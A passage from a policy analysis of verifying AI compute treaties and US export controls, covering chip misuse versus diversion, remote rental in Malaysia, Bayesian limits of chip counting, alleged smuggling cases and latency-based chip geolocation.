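This is misuse, since the chips haven't moved. The framework classifies violations by what the party has told the verifier, so the category depends on what the company reports about those days. If it admits to the extra training, the case is 1.B. If it says the chips were serving customers, the case is 1.A. If it leaves the extra work out of its declaration, the case is 2.A.

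The company could also split the work by training a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, saving the weights, and starting a "new" run from them with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule that limits each run separately would permit this. To prevent it, the rule has to count all the training that went into a set of weights, including training by previous owners.

#### A lawful model altered at a hidden site

Here a company trains a model within the rules, then copies the weights and alters the copy on chips that the verifier doesn't know about. The company has neither misused nor diverted declared chips, because the original training was lawful and no declared chip has moved. If the alteration needs a large cluster, it falls under 2.B.

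Misuse often needs much less compute than a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A hundred H100s running for a week do about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.02% of that amount. This might be enough to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and it is far below the scale the framework covers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale. They suggest that special security features in chips might help by encrypting the weights so that only other chips with the same features can read them.

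Calling this a diversion of weights would be misleading, because diversion normally leaves less of something at the declared site, and here the original file is still there. Whether the alteration is a breach depends on the agreement. A rule against removing safety training would prohibit it, but a limit on total FLOP would do so only if the original model was already very close to the limit.

### Renting chips in a third country

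In all these cases, the owner of the chips does the prohibited work. Many companies that train models rent their chips instead, and the renter can be in another country.

Suppose a company installs Nvidia chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and rents them out. A customer in Shenzhen opens an account, uploads its code and data, trains a model on the chips and downloads the weights. An inspector in Johor would find no chips missing, because they never left. According to an AFP report that Head Topics reposted as *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, the investor Stephen Wu used the route from Johor to Shenzhen to illustrate that US rules restricted where chips go but not who uses them.

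Chinese companies could rent even Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips this way in Southeast Asia, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips were probably smuggled onward, but Chinese companies that could rent them had less need to risk smuggling.

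#### What the rules said before November 2026

For years, US export law had treated chips and their computing power differently. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a company that rents out a computer doesn't ship goods, software or technology to the user.

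In October 2023, BIS prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. It also issued guidance on using chips to train AI models for military or weapons purposes, and advised exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. These changes did not make the rules clearer. Chip sellers can't easily apply a test based on a model's purpose, since the same model can write advertisements and help plan an attack. Ordinary commercial rental to Chinese companies still appeared lawful.

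BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access, but Congress did not pass it.

#### What the new rule changes

The November rule has separate provisions for diversion and for use. To limit diversion, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. No licence is needed if the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered company and the supplier files monthly reports. The provision for use controls remote access, based on how much computing power a foreign data center gives to restricted companies.

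The permitted amount is small. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed it, as would five racks of GB200 systems with 72 chips each. BIS adds up restricted companies' access across "linked data centers", which share work over a network, so a provider can't stay below the limit just by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

A licence is also required when an intermediary uses the remote chips to train or supply models for a restricted company (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If a data center refuses to provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

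When a chip already abroad changes from a permitted to a prohibited use, BIS regards the change as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chip stays in the same rack, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS has in effect stretched a term for movement to cover a change of use, much as Carlson reads "diversion" in nuclear law.

The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. And while it tightens control over chips, it removes the export classification for model weights, which was part of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

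#### Was the earlier rental a breach?

BIS says the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It has urged companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

The table shows how this reading differs from the new control on remote access in a case where the exporter knew about the rental in advance, the Chinese company did not buy the chips, and no other licence requirement applied.

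| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Licence needed under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | Licence needed under the 2026 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

There is a case for BIS's reading, because its older advice was about renting out computing power, while the 2023 rule was about shipping chips. If a seller shipped 10,000 chips to Malaysia knowing that a single Chinese company would use nearly all of them, it arguably shipped them "for" that company, even if the rental itself was unregulated.

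But the evidence for a gap is stronger. BIS had advised for years that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and the 2023 rule contained no explicit 50% test. Legal 500 concludes that, before November, US controls did not bar data centers from offering this kind of remote access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule, given that BIS had asked Congress for a new law.

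The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which also suggests that the existing controls did not already cover the same activity. The rule gives data centers that were already serving restricted companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

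Most of the earlier rental was therefore probably a lawful use of a gap in the rules. Its legality is doubtful where a Chinese company bought the chips or used most of a data center, and no court appears to have ruled on such cases. Chinese AI companies seem to have expected the gap to close. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on 12 November that they were trying to secure capacity overseas before a rule came in.

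#### Rental under an AI treaty

Renting out a declared chip is not diversion, because the chip stays at its declared location. It is misuse only if a rule restricts who can use the chip or what they can use it for. Under the November rule, a foreign data center that starts serving a Chinese company above the limit without a licence has misused its chips, even if the company only runs a translation service on them.

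A treaty on AI training would probably restrict the work instead. If the host country had joined the treaty, its data centers would have to declare what their customers did, and false or missing declarations would count as misuse. If it had not joined, the verifier might receive no declarations from them. A large cluster there would fall under 2.B even if its owner advertised it online. Baker and colleagues want commitments from every state that hosts large-scale AI compute, since any of them could rent it to a party to the agreement.

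The verifier would also have to decide whether to blame the provider or the customer. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations. Reporting a customer would shift suspicion away from the provider and onto the customer, while a provider that stays silent might be complicit. This works only if the provider can tell what its customers are doing. Some chips now offer Confidential Computing, a security feature that cloud customers commonly use to hide their work from the provider, so an honest provider might not know about a violation.

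## Why counting chips cannot show what they compute

The inspectors who counted 30,000 chips in January and again in July found nothing wrong, although the operator had trained a prohibited model in between. More careful counting would not have helped them, for a reason that is short enough to set out as an argument:

1. Hardware accounting observes how many chips there are, which ones they are, where they are and who holds them.
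2. If the chips can do both permitted and prohibited work, these readings are the same whichever they do.
3. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a party has cheated cannot help an inspector decide if it has.
4. So hardware accounting, however accurate, cannot detect misuse of declared compute.

People who design verification schemes seem to accept that counting chips cannot show what they compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) has inspectors count chips mainly to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centers. Verifying that nobody is using those chips for a large training run is a separate goal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, which aren't fully independent because Scher is the lead author of two. Seven include a registry of chip locations,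 and all eight include some measure to prevent or detect violations at sites already under monitoring.

### Adding a power meter

This argument is only about hardware accounting. Besides counting chips, inspectors could record how much electricity each server draws or log the hours when each chip was active. Those readings help, but they are a form of use accounting because they describe what the chips did between two dates.

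The distinction between counting chips and measuring their use matters in practice because a government that accepts the first has not necessarily accepted the second. Baker and colleagues note that declaring who owns which clusters is less sensitive than declaring what ran on them, which would include a company's model weights and training code. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Negotiators could therefore agree on counting first and leave use for later, perhaps without noticing how much they had left out.

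Chip-hours are also harder to interpret than serial numbers. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If 10,000 H100s were active all day, they might have done anywhere from less than 10^22 to nearly 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Existing laws on training compute have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24. If it owned enough chips for the larger run, a complete registry of those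 chips would not show that the reported figure was false.

### What training does to a chip

A harder objection is that nuclear material accountancy, to which Ansari likens a chip registry, does catch some misuse, such as enriching declared uranium further than reported.

Inspectors can learn part of uranium's history by measuring it, because processing changes the material. But a chip that has spent a month on a prohibited training run has the same serial number and sits in the same rack as before, and the operator can overwrite its memory with the next job. Heavy use does wear chips out, so an operator that trains in secret might report a few more failures than usual, but a busy inference service would wear them out too.

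Chips can keep some record of their work. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions and memory traffic. An inspector who reads a counter of operations is measuring how much a chip is used, which goes beyond counting chips. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering chips against a determined cheater.

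Koopmanschap and Barten list tamper-proof cameras among the means of verifying chip activity. A camera can show a technician removing a server or bypassing a meter, which makes the other evidence more trustworthy. But a camera alone would do little to distinguish training from inference, because a rack would look much the same during either.

The comparison with nuclear accountancy holds for diversion but mostly fails for misuse. Iraq had to bring undeclared uranium to Tuwaitha to keep its plutonium experiments out of the accounts, but a chip operator can misuse declared chips without changing anything the registry records.

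### A likelihood ratio of one

The premise about evidence follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how much an observation should change someone's mind. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds of misuse after the count = odds before × (chance of this result if there was misuse ÷ chance of this result if there was none)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that an operator has misused its chips, which is odds of 1 to 9. She counts the chips, and they all match the registry. Honest operators pass this check, say, 98% of the time and fail the rest because a clerk mistyped a serial number. Operators who misuse their chips also pass 98% of the time, since typing errors don't depend on what the chips compute. The ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.98 = 1, so the odds are still 1 to 9 and the inspector should still put the chance of misuse at 10%.

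The same result is strong evidence against diversion. If operators who divert chips pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.05, and a 10% suspicion of diversion falls to about 0.6%. Passing a second independent count would lower it further. For misuse, the ratio is one for every count, so the inspector would learn no more from weekly counts than from annual ones.

Inspectors have to consider both kinds of cheating together. Suppose that before the count, the inspector thinks there is a 70% chance the operator is complying, a 15% chance of misuse and a 15% chance of diversion. This assumes, for simplicity, that the operator doesn't do both.

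| | Before the count | After a clean count that misses 5% of diversions | After a clean count that misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 70% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| Misuse | 15% | 17.5% | 17.6% |
| Diversion | 15% | 0.9% | 0% |

The clean count nearly rules out diversion, so the inspector is right to be more confident that the operator is complying. The probability of misuse also rises slightly, even though the count contains no evidence of it. Compliance and misuse keep their earlier ratio of 70 to 15, so both become more likely as diversion becomes less likely.

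Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might consider 90% confidence in a claim sufficient. An inspector who started with these probabilities could not reach 90% confidence in compliance by counting chips, even if the count was perfect. To reach it, she needs an observation that is more likely when the chips do permitted work than when they don't.

The starting figures are invented. An inspector who trusted the operator more would start above 90%, but her confidence about how the chips are used would then come from that trust rather than from counting them.

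### Removing 10,000 chips, or 10% of the hours

Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 H100-equivalents and wants to do a prohibited training run of 10^26 FLOP. It could move 10,000 of the chips to a hidden site and train there, or leave all the chips in place and give the run 10% of their time. The table assumes 40% utilisation in both cases.

| | 10,000 chips diverted | 10% of all chip-hours misused |
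|---|---|---|
| Chips at the declared site | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Difference from the registry | 10,000 missing | None |
| Chip-hours a day for the run | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| FLOP a day for the run | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | 289 | 289 |

The run gets the same amount of computation either way, and the operator gives up the same capacity for other work, but only diversion leaves chips missing. If inspectors picked 50 serial numbers at random from the registry and asked to see those chips, they would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one missing. They could check all 100,000 serial numbers and still not detect the misuse, because every chip would be present.

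Misuse would also give the operator more freedom over timing. An operator that keeps the chips together can use all 100,000 at once, finish in about 29 days, and then return them to their declared work. This still takes only 10% of the chip-hours available over the 289 days. It would be hard to hide from customers who lost service, but an operator with few outside customers might manage it between two inspections.

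### Limits on owning chips

Some rules restrict only what a party owns, so inspectors can verify them without knowing what the chips compute. If an agreement limits a country to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a country with 100,000 complies no matter what it runs on them. Baker and colleagues say that to verify such a cap, inspectors need only declarations of ownership and a check for large undeclared clusters.

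How much a chip count can show therefore depends on the rule. The table follows Baker and colleagues' account of narrower rules and adds the broad rule that their full framework covers.

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | Does it need to check use? |
|---|---|---|
| A party may own no more than a set amount of compute | It has no large undeclared clusters | No |
| A company must run the model it says it is running | Its declared work is accurate | Yes |
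| A party may not do certain kinds of large-scale training | How much compute went to development, and what that development was | Yes |
| All large-scale training and deployment must follow the rules | No violation in declared or undeclared use | Yes |

A government could try to avoid the problem by limiting chip ownership enough to make prohibited training impractical. At 40% utilisation, a party with 750 H100-equivalents would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could verify compliance with that limit without checking what the chips were computing.

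A limit of 750 chips would also prevent most of the permitted work. A country could not run AI services for millions of people on that many chips, and if it had enough for those services, it could probably train a prohibited model as well. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production. They regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. Inspectors would then not need to tell one kind of work from another, because any work would be a breach, but they would still have to verify that the chips stayed off.

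### When permitted and prohibited work look alike

AI chips lack distinguishability, which *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) defines as how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two uses look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to verify an arms control agreement.

Warships are an example of high distinguishability. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers and provided for no inspections. Each country could rely on its own intelligence services, because a battleship has heavy armour and large guns that merchant ships don't have. In terms of the likelihood ratio, an observer would be very unlikely to see an extra battleship in a shipyard if the country were complying.

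Vaynman and Volpe assess distinguishability by four attributes. They had military and civilian uses in mind, but the attributes also fit permitted and prohibited work on a cluster that serves both:

- *Physical characteristics.* Both kinds of work run on the same chips, in the same racks, with the same cooling.
- *Development pathway.* A company that wants a cluster for lawful training buys the same equipment and hires the same engineers as one that plans to exceed the limit.
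- *Deployment.* Both kinds of work take place in the same hall. The network may offer a clue if the operator has declared only inference, but not if it has declared some lawful training.
- *Speed of conversion.* The operator can switch by loading different software, while a shipyard might need months to turn a merchant ship into a poor warship.

A mixed cluster scores low on all four. An ordinary 9 × 10^25 FLOP run and a prohibited 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP run could use the same code and data until the last few days.

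Nuclear plants posed a similar problem. Vaynman and Volpe quote a US official who said in 1967, during negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that countries could often find nuclear plants by their own means but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspection. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, yet states accepted inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they did so because the technology was niche, so an inspector who learned everything about a country's civilian reactors would have learned little about its army or the rest of its economy.

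The prospects are worse for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and that are also in wide use, because inspections might expose many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They studied 24 technologies and found that agreements failed for almost all those in the dead zone. In the late 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union kept asking to include the US Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to offer a way to verify that the shuttle was not a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the same zone, and attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges".

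That forecast is probably too pessimistic for limits on training. Vaynman and Volpe were writing mainly about military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their source code, but a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

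Daley still sees a serious conflict between verification and secrecy, because one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check whether a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily the operator uses them, what traffic crosses the network, and what the training consists of. Together, these details could reveal which sites do national security work and how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis. Daley thinks no one has yet shown that a monitor could obtain evidence of compliance from a hostile state without also learning its secrets.

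The chip inventory is the least revealing item on Daley's list and the one that cannot show what the chips compute. Governments therefore have a reason to accept chip counts and resist the other items. An agreement limited to chip counts would be good at detecting diversion but would miss nearly all misuse.

Negotiators can sometimes make violations easier to distinguish from permitted activity by restricting something easier to observe. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which was far more observable than research or production. An AI agreement could require operators to keep inference and training at separate sites, and to equip the inference sites only with hardware unsuitable for training. A training cluster at an inference site would then itself breach the agreement, and inspectors could find it by checking the equipment. They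 would still need other evidence about what the training sites were doing.

### What a count contributes

A count is evidence against misuse if it shows too few chips for the prohibited run. Even at their peak rate, 750 H100s would yield only about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, so an inspector who trusted that count could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP there in that time. The likelihood ratio is then zero, and it is one only when the count shows enough chips for the violation.

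Scher and Thiergart would use this to exclude sites that are too small to matter, so that inspectors could concentrate on the rest. They warn that developers may learn to split a large run among several sites. For example, a data center with 5,000 H100s could not reach 10^26 FLOP in six months, even at peak rate, but four of them working together at 40% utilisation could do about 1.3 × 10^26 in that time. Inspectors therefore have to add up all the chips a party could combine before they exclude any site, and they need a registry to do that.

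The registry is also used to calculate the total chip-hours from which use accounting starts. A data center with 100,000 H100s has about 437 million chip-hours in six months. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. The operator would have to account for at least 84% of the total to show that too few hours were left for such a run. If the chips could reach 90% utilisation, the run would take only about 31 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to account for at least 93%. Both calculations are wrong if the data center has chips that are missing from the registry.

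Chip registries would have large gaps at first. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners, but the data centers it identified house only 15% of the total. It was looking for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a treaty inspectorate should do better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors obtain several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. It says that even secret government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

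Even a good method of checking how chips are used depends on accounting for the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan everything that AI models receive and produce, in order to detect prohibited research. Such research might need relatively few chips, so the scan would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. A developer could also do the research on a small secret cluster, then use the results to train a model on a large declared one. To stop this, inspectors would have to find the secret cluster or recognise the training on the declared chips. Counting the declared chips would not do either.

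## Moving chips to hidden sites and how it could be detected

The closest precedent for hiding AI chips in breach of a treaty is smuggling, because no inspector has yet had to look for chips hidden that way. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and traders have found ways around the rule.

The largest criminal case so far became public on 19 March 2026. US prosecutors charged three men over servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. One of the three, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the company in 1993, according to Fortune (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. The account below is the prosecutors', and no court has yet tested it.

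### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and to pose as the servers' final user. The manufacturer often delivered the servers through Taiwan. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

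The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later inspected it too. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for such visits by setting out thousands of non-working replica servers when the real ones were already in China. Before the Commerce inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and put them on the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded this. It is unclear whether the replicas deceived the auditors or inspectors.

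Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee quotes an earlier report of the same trick. The December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put the copies on other servers.

Swapping labels works because reading a label doesn't verify the chip it is attached to. In the earlier example, a clean count lowered an inspector's estimate of the probability of diversion from 10% to about 0.6%, because few operators who divert chips would pass. If dummies let 80% of them pass, compared with 98% of honest operators, her estimate falls only to about 8%, even though she reads every serial number correctly.

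An inspector could better detect dummy servers by choosing servers at random, having the staff switch them on, and timing a standard calculation. A dummy without working chips would fail immediately. If one server in ten was a dummy, 20 random tests would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. The inspector should also arrive unannounced, because the staging that prosecutors describe took preparation.

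The smuggling record is a poor guide to how well treaty inspectors would detect diversion. The defendants allegedly set out to deceive a supplier's compliance staff and a short-staffed export agency. Nobody had sealed the servers on arrival, no inspectors lived near the warehouse, and apparently no one checking the stock owned the cameras. Resident inspectors would have been much harder to fool. But a government that broke a treaty could use its police to keep inspectors away, whereas smugglers are private citizens who have to avoid the police.

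### How many chips have gone missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of diverted computing power in two ways. It first added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations, chips that never arrived and smuggling that nobody noticed. The last adjustment is the most uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of diverted computing power is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

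The other method starts from the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then allowed for chips that bypass the sellers. This gave about 700,000 chips. The combined estimate is a weighted blend of the two.

Two unproven cases make up nearly 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000, and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from a calculation similar to those nuclear inspectors use. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. Those chips may have gone to China, but the discrepancy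 doesn't show where they went. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on 23 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Two other estimates are in the same range:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
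| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement carries less weight. ChinaTalk projected forward the figure from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its market estimate. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers claimed a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

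Customs records offer more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of chip smuggling. However, two countries' records of legal trade can also differ, for example when they classify goods differently, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

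Trade records can also identify routes and buyers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It identified three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. One is direct purchase by universities and research institutes. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists examples from Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and other cities. A Peking University health centre, for instance, awarded a contract for medical AI equipment that included a restricted Nvidia network switch. In earlier work with The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan.

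Unlike a national estimate, a procurement notice names a buyer, but it doesn't prove that the chips were delivered. A secret military project would also be unlikely to publish one.

Chip smuggling is well established, but its scale is uncertain by a factor of about five. Epoch AI's list includes a case in which a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Prosecutors have brought further charges this year, including those over an alleged route through Thailand described in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported, but that claim is no longer tenable given these cases.

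Most of these chips might not stay hidden under a treaty. They are hidden from American export officials, but their owners in China have little reason to conceal them from the Chinese government. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them like any other chips.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

A chip that can prove where it is would make both dummies and secret shipments much harder. Satellite navigation isn't suitable, because the signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative uses the time a message takes to reach the chip and return. It works like this:

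1. The verifier runs a trusted "landmark" server at a known place.
2. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and stops the clock.
5. The verifier calculates how far away the chip could be, given that no signal travels faster than light.

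The last step is simple arithmetic:

maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from it after 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of Singapore. This rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

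A cheater can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. A relay in Singapore wouldn't help the cheater, since it would have to forward each new number to the real chip and wait for the signature. The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's signing key, because a different device in Singapore could then answer.

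This test is better suited to export control than to verifying a treaty. An export official wants to know whether a chip has crossed into China, and 750 km is precise enough for that. But that circle also includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra, so an operator could move the chip from its declared hall in Johor to a secret one in Kuala Lumpur and still pass. Closer landmarks would help, although they would make small delays in the chip and the network matter more. In a country as large as China or the United States, the method could confirm the region but probably not the building. It also doesn't show who is using the chip remotely, or for what.

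Inspectors can't locate a chip that never responds to location checks. But if nearly all chips normally respond, and thousands stopped in the same month, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

The costs look modest. Transformer cites estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using rented cloud servers. Older chips are a bigger problem than cost. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that location checks cannot be added to chips that lack the right firmware, so many chips already in use would stay outside the system for the rest of their working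 lives.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to use location checks or a similar measure. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The House has not passed it as a separate bill.

Supporters have instead tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By 11 November the Senate's version included it and two other bills on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating revised wording later that month, and that the leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip restrictions in the final bill. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia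 scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still described the measures as under consideration. The head of an advocacy group told the programme there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple would pass.

The proposed US Chip Security Act is weaker than its reputation as a chip-tracking law suggests. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows periodic on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, location checks through a landmark server, or another method that the Commerce Department chooses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's 2026 text kept audits as one option among several and gave the department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but is right that audits should be random or at very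 short notice. If the department accepted scheduled audits that only check labels, a warehouse full of dummy chips could pass.

Industry groups opposed the bill, and in March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The company has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which weakens the argument that tracking may be infeasible.

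A more political objection is that foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to an American server and buy Chinese ones instead. Nvidia has linked location checks to "kill switches" that could disable a chip remotely. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch. A treaty might ease this distrust by making an international body the verifier, although states would still have to trust the firmware.

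### What a hidden site needs

Location checks can show that a chip is missing, but inspectors then have to find it. A working cluster needs electricity, cooling, a network and staff, and inspectors can look for signs of each.

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. Ten thousand of them need about 14 megawatts, as much as 11,000 average American homes use. The table compares keeping all 10,000 chips in one building with spreading them over 625 sites.

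| Need | 10,000 H100s in one building | 16 H100s at each of 625 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 14 megawatts at one grid connection | About 22 kilowatts a site, as much as 18 homes |
| Cooling | Large cooling units, visible from above; heat visible in thermal images | Ordinary air conditioning |
| Network | Large orders for specialised switches and cables | A fast internet connection at every site |
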